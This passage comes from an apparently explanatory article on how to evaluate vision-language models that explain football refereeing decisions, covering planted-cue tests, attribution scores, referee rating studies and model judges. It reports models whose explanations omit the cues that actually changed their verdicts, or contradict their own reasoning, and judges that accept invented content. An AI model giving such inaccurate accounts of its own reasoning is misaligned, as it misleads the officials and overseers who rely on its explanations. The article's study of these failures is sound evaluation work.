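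| Accuracy when the cue misleads | 29–90% | 76–90% |
| Explanations that acknowledge relying on the cue | 41–94% | 0–1% |

The contrast in the last row fits the idea about reasonable cues, since a lake is at least some evidence about a bird. But the cues also differed in strength. Misleading backgrounds lowered one model's accuracy by 64 points, whereas misleading gender never lowered accuracy by more than ten. Gender probably did not change most hair-colour answers, so leaving it out of the explanation may often have been correct. These photographs did not come in pairs either, so nobody can tell which individual answers the cue changed.

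In some chains of thought, the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a program that flags them could catch some unfaithful explanations without changing the input. But they were rarer with image cues, which the explanations were also least likely to mention.

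The rates may not hold for newer models. The researchers saw only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so mentions of cues may have appeared in parts they never read.

### Thirty changed verdicts and six mentions

In a hypothetical test, a league takes 100 clips of tackles and adds a broadcaster's caption reading "yellow card" to the corner of a copy of each. The caption changes 30 of the model's verdicts to yellow, but only six of those 30 explanations mention it.

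The mention rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%. The other 70 clips are excluded because the caption did not change their verdicts. With only 30 cases, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 10% to 37%.

Some of the 30 changes may be accidental, since many VLMs give varying answers to the same input. Suppose four other verdicts changed from yellow to something else when the caption appeared. The caption is an unlikely cause of those, so chance probably produced a similar number of changes towards yellow, which leaves about 26 for the caption. Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether such an imbalance could be an accident. With a changes towards the cue and b changes away from it, the statistic is

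χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b) = (30 − 4)² / 34 ≈ 19.9

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the caption clearly had an effect.

The league should also check whether the six explanations that mention the caption acknowledge its influence. If two mention it only to dismiss it, just four of the 30 (13%) acknowledge that influence. The league should read the 70 explanations for unchanged verdicts too. A model that wrote "I took the caption into account" every time would have a perfect mention rate, but its explanations wouldn't help anyone find the verdicts that the caption had changed.

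This method's main weakness is that it only detects cues that someone thought to plant. A football test should include at least the referee's gestures, the shirt colours, the score and the commentary. The commentary may account for part of Gemini-3-Flash's gain from audio on RefereeBench. A model that passes the test for all four cues may still be relying on the crowd's reaction.

### Changing the reasons

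The opposite approach is to change something that should matter and see whether the verdict follows. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, did this with a driving decision. An automated car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, so overtaking is illegal. In an earlier study, most experts on automated driving had nevertheless recommended overtaking in this situation. Three versions of GPT-4.1 received a simulated view of the road, a description of the traffic and, in some runs, a list of 13 human considerations such as safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake in 30 runs:

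| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of reasons, with or without prompted reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| List, with step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| List, with a comparison of both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The list clearly changed the decisions, but the experiment doesn't show which of the 13 reasons were responsible, because they always appeared together. The list also came with instructions to put physical safety first and weigh legality against the other considerations. The models may have responded mainly to the instruction about legality, which let them treat the law as one factor among several. Leaving out one reason at a time would help separate these effects.

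Suryana and colleagues then kept the list, added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances for GPT-4.1, with 30 runs for each of 120 combinations. They fitted a statistical model to the results, which gives these probabilities of overtaking when one circumstance changes at a time:

| Circumstance | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming car very close, no other pressure | 12.4% |
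| Oncoming car much further away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Instruction to explain in a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the safety margin, as a human driver would. Oddly, a passenger in a hurry made it less likely to overtake. A longer wait behind the cyclist had no significant effect on its decision, so an explanation that justified overtaking by the long wait would be suspect. Suryana and colleagues did not compare individual explanations with circumstances in this way, but their method makes this comparison possible.

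In all 360 explanations they checked, the model acknowledged that overtaking was illegal, whether it had decided to overtake or stay behind. This doesn't show how much weight the law had in the decision, so it would be worth testing whether the explanations reflect what drove it.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because the length of an explanation should not affect whether the model stays behind a cyclist. On an empty road, the effect went the other way. GPT-4.1 overtook in 97% of runs with short explanations and in 50% or 77% with unlimited ones, depending on the style of reasoning. The written reasoning may influence the decision, so that shortening it changes the outcome, or the instruction to be brief may act as a cue. Either way, a league that tests a VLM with long explanations and then asks for two sentences on the pitchside screen may get different decisions from those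 it saw in testing.

The paper's abstract describes the method as a test of causal influence, but its discussion disclaims any causal link between reasons and decisions. Both are partly right. In the first experiment, adding the list caused the change in decisions, since nothing else differed between the prompts, but how the model used the reasons is unknown.

For the late slide, a league could make the following changes:

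| Change to the clip | What should happen if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| The defender slides more slowly | Fewer yellow cards |
| The boot stops short of the ankle | Fewer yellow cards |
| The clip ends before the referee's gesture | No difference |
| The teams swap shirt colours | No difference |

The first two changes need to be tested on many clips, because changing a real reason won't always change the verdict. If speed and contact were each enough for a yellow, removing either one would leave the verdict the same, even though both contributed to it. These changes are also hard to make. Cutting a clip short is easy, but a digitally altered slide may look unnatural, and the model may respond to that. The league could instead compare real tackles at different speeds, though these will differ in other ways too.

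### Comparing a stated rule with later decisions

*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the decisions of five VLMs and 173 people with the rules they stated. The researchers coloured between 0% and 100% of each line drawing. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, and others had an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. Simple shapes, such as pentagons, served as a comparison because they have no usual colour.

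Each participant stated what percentage of an object's pixels must be a given colour, such as red, for the object to count as that colour. They also named the colours of objects in the drawings. A decision was faithful if it followed from the participant's stated threshold. As with "reckless", there is no correct threshold, so the researchers could measure whether decisions followed the rule without judging whether the decisions were right.

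The models almost always followed their rules when an object was completely white or completely coloured, but much less often when it was partly coloured. For objects in their usual colour, the rate of rule-following fell as low as about 40% for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and close to 20% for Qwen3.5-9B. According to the abstract, GPT-5-mini broke its rules in nearly 60% of cases, which appears to describe this low point rather than an average over all drawings.

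Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall but still made striking mistakes. Given an apple that was 10% red, it set a threshold of 30%, estimated that 15–25% of the apple was red, described it as "predominantly white" and then answered "red". Misjudging the amount of colour can't explain such cases, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini both estimated it quite accurately when asked directly. Familiarity with the object mattered more. Even after the researchers controlled for the amount of detail in the drawings, the models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their usual colour than for shapes. Whatever rule it had stated, a football VLM might likewise give a yellow card for any sliding tackle from behind because such tackles often get one.

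The evidence that humans follow their rules and VLMs don't is weaker than the paper's subtitle suggests. The rate at which people's answers matched their stated thresholds fell to about 30% in the middle range, below GPT-5-mini's lowest rate. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings gave 60% on average, but their answers implied 33%. Those who stated it afterwards gave 52%, but their answers implied 26%.

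Nemitz and colleagues argue that people try to follow their rules but overestimate how much of an object is coloured. When the researchers replaced people's stated thresholds with those implied by their answers, agreement stayed above 80%. But thresholds derived from people's answers are bound to fit those answers fairly well, and the paper doesn't report the same adjustment for the models. The paper also cites errors of 10 to 20 points in human estimates, which are smaller than the gaps of about 26 points. Better evidence of a difference between people and models is that only people treated familiar objects and shapes alike.

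When the models saw a drawing before stating a threshold, the threshold rose with the amount of colour in the drawing, from about 30% to over 60% for Qwen3.5-9B. This drift disappeared when they stated the threshold without seeing a drawing. A league should therefore ask the model for its rule before showing it any clips. The rule might be that a late slide is reckless if the defender is moving fast and hits the opponent. A panel can then record which of 100 late slides meet these conditions, and the league can count how often the model's verdicts match the rule.

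High agreement would not prove that the rule drove the verdicts. Suppose the rule and the referee's gesture indicate the same verdict in 90 of the 100 clips. A model that follows only the gesture will agree with the rule in those 90. The ten clips in which the two conflict can show which one the model follows, so the league should look for more of them.

### Looking inside the model

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used one to compare how much each input contributed to a VLM's answer and to its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is based on Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are pieces of the prompt and patches of the image, and the payoff is the probability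 of the next token. The program hides many combinations of inputs and calculates how much each input changes that probability on average.

This gives a value φ for every input j and output token t. The next step converts these values into shares, so that different tokens are comparable:

r(j, t) = φ(j, t) / Σ |φ(i, t)|

The sum runs over all inputs i. A share is negative if the input made the token less likely. Averaging the shares over the answer's tokens gives one list of contributions, and averaging over the explanation's tokens gives another. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the inputs contributed to both in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

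Suppose the VLM that relied on the referee's gesture had these contributions:

| Input | Verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with the boot and ankle | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Patch with the referee's hand | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Question | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The row products add up to 0.18 (0.07 + 0.07 + 0.04). The squares in each column add up to 0.54, so CC-SHAP is 0.18 / 0.54, or about 0.33. The score is low because the hand mattered most for the verdict and the boot mattered most for the explanation.

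Parcalabescu and Frank tested four VLMs with seven billion parameters each, released in 2023 and 2024. These are the results for 100 open-ended questions about photographs, with explanations that the models wrote after answering:

| Model | Contribution of text to the answer | Contribution of text to the explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
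| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

The image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, its contribution rose from 3% for answers to 31% for explanations, so the model apparently made little use of the image when answering and then drew on it to justify the answer. The large share for text is partly expected, since a model has to read the question to answer it. The newest model, mPLUG-Owl3, had the most similar contributions between answers and explanations, and current VLMs may do better.

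An explanation can also legitimately draw on more of the image than a one-word answer does. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody can say exactly what the contributions should be, so CC-SHAP is better for comparing models than for passing or failing one explanation. It takes 7 to 25 minutes per example on a single graphics processor, even though Parcalabescu and Frank divided most images into only 36 patches. In a wide shot of a tackle, the boot, ankle and ball would probably share one patch, and using smaller patches or more frames would increase the run time.

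*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 pairs of nearly identical images, in which an object may have changed colour, moved or disappeared. The researchers examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when computing the next. They found that the model sometimes barely attended to the place where the images differed and seemed to guess, and sometimes attended to the right place but described the change wrongly. In Qwen2.5-VL, the example they analysed, attention to the images also declined as the reasoning continued, so the later sentences of a long explanation may have less to do with the picture.

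Among the 12 models in the main test, GLM-4.5V had the highest success rate at detecting that two images differed (92.5%), but its score for faithful reasoning was only 58.3%. That score mostly measures grounding, because it compares the text with the real differences between the images. The attention maps come closer to testing faithfulness, but high attention to the boot doesn't establish that the boot affected the verdict. To find out, a tester would have to hide the boot and run the model again.

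### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests based on editing the input measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with one another and do not reveal the process that produced them.

Their own results show how misleading such tests can be. On the same open-ended questions, one test rated every explanation from three models faithful, and another rated none of them faithful. The first test truncated the chain of thought and counted a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, since the answer should depend on the reasoning. The second paraphrased it and counted a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. Almost any edit changed the wording of the free-form answers, so the models passed the first test and failed the second. The scores were less extreme for multiple-choice questions. Card decisions also have fixed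 options, so they suit these tests better than open-ended questions do.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Lv and colleagues asked models whether two images were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted contradictory answers. GPT-4o's contradiction rate rose from 5.0% on easy pairs to 22.8% on hard ones, while that of MiniCPM-V-2.6, a much weaker model, fell from 23.0% to 10.9%. MiniCPM-V-2.6's answers were probably not more reliable on the hard pairs. A model that always answers "the same" never contradicts itself, and in the part of the benchmark with several differences per pair, MiniCPM-V-2.6 detected a change only 31.2% of the time.

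Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that planted cues require fewer assumptions than the alternatives. Editing the chain of thought assumes that the answer depends only on that text, but a hidden factor may have produced both. Attribution scores may misrepresent the model. This problem also affects CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank also class as a measure of self-consistency. A tester who plants a cue knows one cause of the changed verdicts, so an explanation that omits the cue is incomplete, regardless of what happened inside the model.

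If changing a cue in the footage changes the verdict and the explanation omits that cue, the explanation is unfaithful in that respect. An explanation that mentions the cue may still omit other causes, so confidence in a model's explanations has to build up over many different changes. Even a long record of such tests is weak evidence about kinds of footage that were not tested.

### The 76% agreement in X-VARS

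Held and colleagues reported that the severity decision in X-VARS's written answer matched the classifier's label in the prompt in 76% of cases. If the language model had simply copied the label, agreement would have been close to 100%, so something else also influenced the text, though we can't tell what from this figure.

Agreement between the classifier and the language model also does not show that the label caused it. Both use features from the same video encoder, so they could reach the same decision independently. They could also agree because both often choose the most common verdict. If the classifier chose "no card" for 60% of clips and the language model for 80%, both would choose "no card" for 48% of clips by chance alone.

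For severity, the classifier was accurate on 52% of clips and the written answer on 62%. If these figures and the 24% disagreement rate come from the same clips, the share where only the text was right must be 10 percentage points larger than the share where only the classifier was right. The two shares can't total more than 24%, so the text alone was right on 10% to 17% of clips and the classifier alone on at most 7%. When the text departed from the label, it therefore corrected the classifier more often than it introduced an error.

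That could mean the language model detected something in the video that the classifier missed. But its gains on common verdicts came with losses on rarer ones. It may instead have learned from the referees' answers that most fouls deserve no card, and favoured that verdict regardless of the clip. An explanation that cited the tackle's low intensity would then be unfaithful, even if the intensity really was low.

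Two experiments would help to separate these possibilities. One keeps the clip and changes the label in the prompt from "no card" to "yellow card", and the other keeps the label and substitutes a different clip. If the verdict changes with the label but not with the clip, the video has little influence on it. The label would probably rarely appear in X-VARS's explanations, because the model learned to explain decisions from referees who were never given a label.

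## Having experts rate explanations

Referees may think an explanation is a poor account of a decision even if it describes the clip correctly, fits Law 12 and reflects what led to the verdict. It may focus on a minor detail, or justify a card that nobody who knows the game would give. Asking referees to rate the explanation tests this directly. Their ratings show whether people who know the Laws accept the reasons, but not whether the explanation is faithful, because the referees see only the clip and the text.

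### The X-VARS ratings

Held and colleagues asked 20 referees to rate explanations by X-VARS and by other referees. The raters had officiated between 85 and 850 matches, 490 on average. Each assessed 20 random five-second clips with no time limit, without knowing whether a person or the model had written the explanation. They gave a single rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), considering whether the explanation was consistent with the video and whether the decision and the explanation followed the Laws.

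| Rating | Referees' explanations | X-VARS's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| Published mean | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean recomputed from the percentages | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 13% | 20% |

The gap between the means is 0.13, slightly less than the difference between the rounded figures. But raters disagreed with X-VARS about 1.5 times as often as with the referees (20% against 13%). This barely affects the mean, because much of the difference comes from ratings of 2 instead of 3. A league would probably care more about how many explanations its referees reject than about how many get a 5 instead of a 4.

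X-VARS also got a higher score than the referee in 46% of clips. Held and colleagues don't say how many of the other 54% were ties. If the two ratings for each clip were independent draws from the published distributions, X-VARS would be ahead in 31% of pairs, the referee would be ahead in 36%, and 33% would be ties. Excluding ties, X-VARS would be ahead in 46% of pairs, which matches the published figure. So the 46% may well exclude ties, in which case the referees were ahead in the other 54%.

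### How large the gap could be

Held and colleagues conclude that X-VARS explains its decisions "at a level comparable to human referees". They report no confidence interval, and they don't say how many ratings each kind of explanation received. Twenty referees each assessed 20 clips, for a total of 400 assessments. That gives about 200 ratings of each kind if each assessment covered one explanation, or 400 if it covered both.

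Ratings by the same person are also not independent. A strict referee gives low marks to everything, which does little harm here as long as each referee rated both kinds of explanation equally often, because the strictness cancels out in the comparison. A referee's taste for one kind of explanation does not cancel out. Neither do differences between clips, if X-VARS does well on some and badly on others. The variance of the measured gap is then roughly

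T² / R + K² / C + E² / N

T is how much the gap varies between referees, K is how much it varies between clips, and E is the remaining variation in a single comparison. R is the number of referees, C is the number of different clips, and N is the total number of comparisons.

Meng and colleagues provide a rough value for T. They had three referees certified by the Chinese Football Association rate the explanations that their system, SoccerRef-Agents, and GPT-4o gave for 50 video questions. The referees rated SoccerRef-Agents higher by 0.06, 0.54 and 0.38 points. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.24, though some of that is chance. The ranges below use T = 0.25 and a guess of 0.6 for K. They also use E = 1.39, which makes the total match the spread of the X-VARS ratings.

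| Assumption about the X-VARS study | 95% range for the referees' lead |
|---|---|
| 200 ratings of each kind, all independent | −0.08 to 0.34 |
| 400 ratings of each kind, all independent | −0.02 to 0.28 |
| 400 of each kind on 400 different clips, with T and K as above | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| 400 of each kind, but all referees saw the same 20 clips | −0.19 to 0.45 |

All four ranges include zero, so the two kinds of explanation may be equally good. They also include a quarter-point lead for the referees, which would result if one in four X-VARS explanations were a full grade worse. To claim human level, researchers have to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the whole range lies within it. If that gap were a quarter of a point, the X-VARS study would fail under each of these assumptions.

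The result is also an average over mostly ordinary fouls. Most clips where raters disagreed with X-VARS showed types of foul that were rare in its training data, such as a push or an elbow to the face. Suppose these types made up a fifth of the clips and 60% of the disagreements. Raters would have rejected X-VARS's explanation for 60% of the rare fouls and 10% of the others. If red cards were as rare as in SoccerNet-MVFoul, at about 1%, only about four of the 400 assessments concerned one.

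### What a single score mixes together

A rating of 2 could mean that the referee would have given a different card, that the explanation described something that never happened, or that it misused the Laws. These faults need different fixes, and a developer can't tell from the published ratings whether X-VARS needs better video features or better training on Law 12.

The verdict probably raised some ratings and lowered others. A referee who would have shown a yellow card may mark down an accurate explanation of "no card", while giving reasons for a verdict may make it look more acceptable. Raters gave 76% of X-VARS's explanations a 4 or 5, although its severity decisions matched the answer key on only 62% of test clips. They gave 79% of the human explanations a 4 or 5, whereas the referees who judged 77 incidents independently matched the key 60% of the time. These comparisons are loose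 because the clips and questions differed. Asking raters for their own verdict first is the simplest precaution against this influence.

*SportsGPT* (2025), which presents a system that writes reports on athletes' movements, had experts rate comprehensiveness and accuracy separately. Three senior specialists rated 60 reports without knowing their source. They rated the system only slightly above Claude 4.5 Opus on comprehensiveness (3.75 against 3.65) but well above it on accuracy (3.80 against 3.00). With a single scale, the thoroughness of Claude's reports could have offset some of their errors in the rating.

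### A better rating study

*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, is still a good template for several parts of the procedure. Annotators first answered the question themselves, then rated a human explanation and a model's explanation without knowing which was which. They used a four-step scale from "no" to "yes" and ticked any shortcomings. Three people rated each item. They ticked "untrue to the image" for 15.9% of the best model's explanations and insufficient justification for 25.0%, so its reasoning needed more work than its descriptions.

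In that procedure, the researchers discarded ratings by annotators who got the answer wrong and rated only explanations of correct answers, which would be wrong for refereeing. If referees split 60 to 40 on a foul, the same policy would discard the ratings of the 40%. It would also leave out explanations of mistaken verdicts, which are the most likely to mislead a VAR.

A league could instead put these questions to each referee, in this order:

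| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Which cards, if any, would you accept for this foul? | Records the rater's view before the text can influence it |
| Does the explanation describe anything that did not happen, or omit something decisive? | Checks the events |
| If the events were as described, would Law 12 support this verdict? | Checks the reasoning separately from the events |
| Would you be content to give this explanation to the player? | Overall rating |

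The first answer lets the league compare ratings from referees who accept the verdict with ratings from those who reject it. Suppose one explanation of a yellow card averages 4.4 among referees who accept the card and 2.1 among those who don't, while another averages 4.0 and 3.6. If both describe the tackle accurately, the second is the better justification, because even referees who reject the card can see the case for it.

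Ratings will be more reliable for some questions than for others. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators rated art critiques written by VLMs. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.54 on coverage and language quality but only 0.35 on accuracy, depth and cultural fit. Referees will likewise agree more about whether a text is clear than about whether it applies "reckless" properly, so the second question needs more referees.

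Showing raters a reference explanation would raise their agreement, but for a disputed tackle it would also indicate to referees which verdict to favour. *ExPO-HM* (2025), which concerns explanations of hateful memes, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, among annotators who had a human-written explanation for reference.

The raters should be referees at the level where the league will use the system, and none of them should have written the explanations in the test. Hiding whether a referee or the model wrote an explanation was fairly easy with X-VARS, because it learned from short referee answers, many of them machine-translated. A current general VLM writes longer and smoother text, so researchers would have to match its explanations and the referees' in length and layout, then ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each one. If they guess right much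 more often than half the time, the blinding has failed.

A few deliberately bad explanations show whether raters are paying attention. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) included interpretations that did not fit the meme and expected evaluators to give them low scores. A football study could include explanations taken from a different clip, or subtler ones that change a single event, for example from contact with the ball to contact with the ankle.

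Each referee should see both explanations of a clip, in random order, so that differences in difficulty between clips don't affect the comparison. If the two explanations defend different cards, the referee may only be choosing between the cards, so in at least half of the pairs both explanations should defend the same card. Referees should also be able to rate a pair as equally good or equally bad, or many close calls will become random choices.

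A random sample of 200 clips would contain about two red cards. The league could instead pick 50 clips for each level of severity, report the results for each level, and weight them by how common each level is to get an overall figure. In the invented example above, a sample with equal numbers of rare and common fouls would show a rejection rate of 35%. Weighting the rare fouls at one-fifth brings the overall rate back to 20%, and the sample also provides a usable estimate for the rare fouls.

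**Numbers.** The formula for the X-VARS gap also gives the approximate margin of error for a new study in which every referee rates both explanations of each clip they see:

| Design | Comparisons | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 referees, the same 50 clips | 150 | ±0.40 |
| 20 referees, the same 20 clips | 400 | ±0.32 |
| 20 referees, 40 clips each from a pool of 200 | 800 | ±0.17 |
| 40 referees, 40 clips each from a pool of 200 | 1,600 | ±0.13 |
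| 100 referees, 10 clips each from a pool of 200 | 1,000 | ±0.13 |

A hundred referees who each spend perhaps half an hour are as informative as 40 who each spend two hours. The first row has the same size as the video part of Meng and colleagues' study, in which SoccerRef-Agents scored an average of 0.33 higher than GPT-4o (3.06 against 2.73). The three referees may really have preferred it, but the result is weak evidence of what other referees would think. The comparison also included no explanations by human referees, so it can't show how close the system comes to them. Meng and colleagues also cite the ratings as evidence that a good explanation needs both rules and precedents. But the raters never saw a version that lacked either one, and on video the version without the rules made slightly more accurate decisions (42.5% against 40.2%).

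**Analysis.** The analysis should use a mixed model, which estimates the difference between the two kinds of explanation while allowing referees and clips to have their own effects:

rating = average + effect of the source + effect of the referee + effect of the clip + the referee's taste for the source + the clip's effect on the source + error

An analysis that treats all ratings as independent will report too narrow an uncertainty range. *e-ViL* compared systems using a statistical model with annotator effects, and found that annotators rated all four models' explanations significantly worse than the human ones.

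### Overlap with a reference text

A panel of referees is too expensive to convene after every change to a model, so developers want a cheaper substitute. The oldest method is to compare the model's explanation with one a person wrote. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms count as partial matches.

Word overlap doesn't reliably show whether two explanations agree. "The defender touched the ball before the ankle" and "The defender touched the ankle before the ball" contain the same words, but the second describes a foul and the first may not. "He won it cleanly" agrees with the first but shares no words with it. Held and colleagues considered metrics based on word overlap uninformative for this reason, so they ran a human study.

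*e-ViL* compared ten metrics with people's ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The best metric, BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. On questions about film scenes, which allow many different good explanations, its correlation fell to 0.138, and several metrics had no significant correlation. Explaining refereeing decisions is probably more like answering these film questions than answering simple questions about a photograph.

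These metrics are especially poor at checking whether an explanation is grounded in the image. The researchers also trained a language model that was not given the image. On the film scenes, it got a BERTScore of 78.9, and the four systems that did use the image got between 78.4 and 79.4. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) similarly found that one model added content that was not in the image and that its automatic scores didn't reflect this.

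### Multiple-choice reasons

The multiple-choice questions in RefereeBench, by Xu and colleagues, require no free text. Experts work only once, when they write the questions, and testing each later model takes only the time needed to run it. Scores are also comparable from year to year, unlike ratings by different panels.

A model that would have added an imaginary penalty signal to its own explanation still gets full marks if it picks the right option. The wrong options could be made harder to reject. For the late slide, "the opponent needed treatment" might be true without being the reason for a yellow card, so it tests the model's understanding of the law better than an option that the video rules out.

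### Models as judges

The newest substitute is a second model that rates the explanation. It can handle free text and new wordings, and it costs very little. To rate explanations of video, it needs the video as input. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *VideoJudge* that judges given only text did worse than judges given the clip, and that longer reasoning before the rating did not help.

How well model judges agree with people depends heavily on the material. In *DV-World* (2026), a data-visualisation test with a tightly specified scoring guide, weighted kappa was 0.90 among human annotators and 0.82 between the annotators and the best model judge. In *AVENUE* (2026), which used edited videos, the main judge agreed with people on 67.0% of pairs, and people agreed with one another on 71.1%. Experts are harder to match. *VisionQ* (2026) compared 21 judges with researchers' own claims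 about which computer-vision method had produced the better output on a named criterion. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed in 68.6% of cases, compared with 32.2% expected by chance.

Of these studies, *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the rating of explanations. Three people, mostly students, compared pairs of explanations from concept bottleneck models. Each explanation listed the concepts behind an image label. The three were unanimous on only 31.4% of 900 pairs. Five small open models then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. Their summed scores matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences and 83% of the unanimous ones, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Karadag and colleagues chose this scoring method because it did best on the same human data, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

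There is a more favourable view of all this. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even in subjective domains. Most of the studies it cites are about text. The standard is also low when people disagree a lot, and it is easy to misapply. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, calls human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge, but compares the correlation between two people with the correlation between the judge and a consensus of three. A consensus is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. If any two referees' ratings correlate at 0.30, the expected correlations are:

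| | With one referee | With the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary referee | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| A perfect predictor of referees' average opinion | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A judge that reaches 0.41 against the average of three referees is as good as a fourth referee and far from the best possible judge. Its score is higher than the human figure of 0.30, but that does not make it better than a human referee.

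Average agreement can also hide the errors that matter most for refereeing. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), annotators and a GPT-4o judge looked for errors in models' descriptions of scientific figures. The judge was reasonably good at finding wrong numbers, but it caught only 7% of the invented content that people had found, because it accepted plausible fabrications. GPT-4o is now an old model, but an invented stamp on the ankle would be the same kind of error, so newer judges need the same test before anyone relies on them. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) cites recent work on a related bias, in which judges prefer detailed answers even when they conflict with the image.

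Some judges give high marks indiscriminately. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, had several models rate answers about videos from 1 to 5. One judge, Video-LLaVA, gave close to 4 on nearly every type of question. A group of language models that debated the answers using a reference text gave one weak model's answers less than 2. Liu and Zhang used that debate as their standard of comparison, so their study doesn't show how human experts would have rated the answers.

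Liu and Zhang also found that pooling good and bad judges did not reliably help, whereas Karadag and colleagues got their best results from pooling. How each team combined the judgements may explain the difference. Karadag and colleagues added up scores, so a judge that gives everything a 4 doesn't affect the ranking. Liu and Zhang had GPT-4o read the other judges' reviews before giving a final rating, and a glowing review can raise that rating.

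A judge's preference for certain writers is a particular problem for claims that a model has reached human level. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the model judge scored GPT models' texts 0.33 points higher than people did, and Claude models' texts 0.16 points higher. The 0.17-point difference between these biases is larger than the gap between X-VARS and the referees. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four judges compared models' critiques of aesthetic quality with human ones. The judges agreed on which models were strong and which were weak, but disagreed on whether the models below the top group did better than the humans.

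Model judges are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one system than for deciding whether it explains as well as a referee. *Social Caption* (2026), which studies descriptions of social interactions, recommends treating their scores as relative for similar reasons. It also includes a simple check in which judges rate responses paired with the wrong material. The judges correctly gave these low scores, but a complete mismatch is easy to notice. A league with a panel's ratings for 200 clips can set a harder test by changing one event in each explanation and counting how often the judge lowers its score. If the judge misses most of the changes, developers can still use it to check whether a text is clear, but people should check the events.

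## Testing whether explanations help the person who decides

The referees who rated X-VARS's explanations did not use them to make decisions. A VAR who reads a convincing reason for "no card" may accept it and miss a dangerous tackle. To find out whether explanations prevent or cause such mistakes, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without explanations.

Explanations can raise people's opinion of a system even when its answers are wrong. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to judge systems that answered questions about images. Participants saw every image in colour and weren't told that, for half of the items, the systems had received it in greyscale and answered incorrectly. On those items, the half of participants who saw only the answers rated the systems' ability to recognise colours at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 5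 on average. The other half, who also saw explanations, rated it at 1.9 to 2.4. Some of these explanations mentioned colours that the system had guessed from context, such as green for trees.

### Deciding alone, with a verdict and with reasons

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign referees to judge clips unaided, with the model's verdict, or with the verdict and its explanation. The verdict-only condition is essential because a verdict alone can change people's minds. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) consider a verdict shown with the model's confidence an even better comparison, since an explanation should be more useful than a single percentage.

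Researchers then count correct decisions separately for clips the model got right and clips it got wrong. In an invented example, nearly all referees agree on each of 100 tackles, and the model gets 80 of them right.

| Condition | Correct when the model is right (80 clips) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 clips) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee alone | 52 | 12 | 64 |
| With the verdict | 60 | 10 | 70 |
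| With the verdict and explanation | 68 | 6 | 74 |

The explanation raises overall accuracy from 70% to 74%. It also increases over-reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. Referees now make the wrong decision in 14 of the 20 cases the model gets wrong, compared with 10 when they saw only the verdict. If those 14 cases include most of the missed red cards, the league may be worse off despite the higher accuracy.

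The total also depends on how good the model is. If the model is right with probability a, the change in accuracy is

a × (gain when it is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong)

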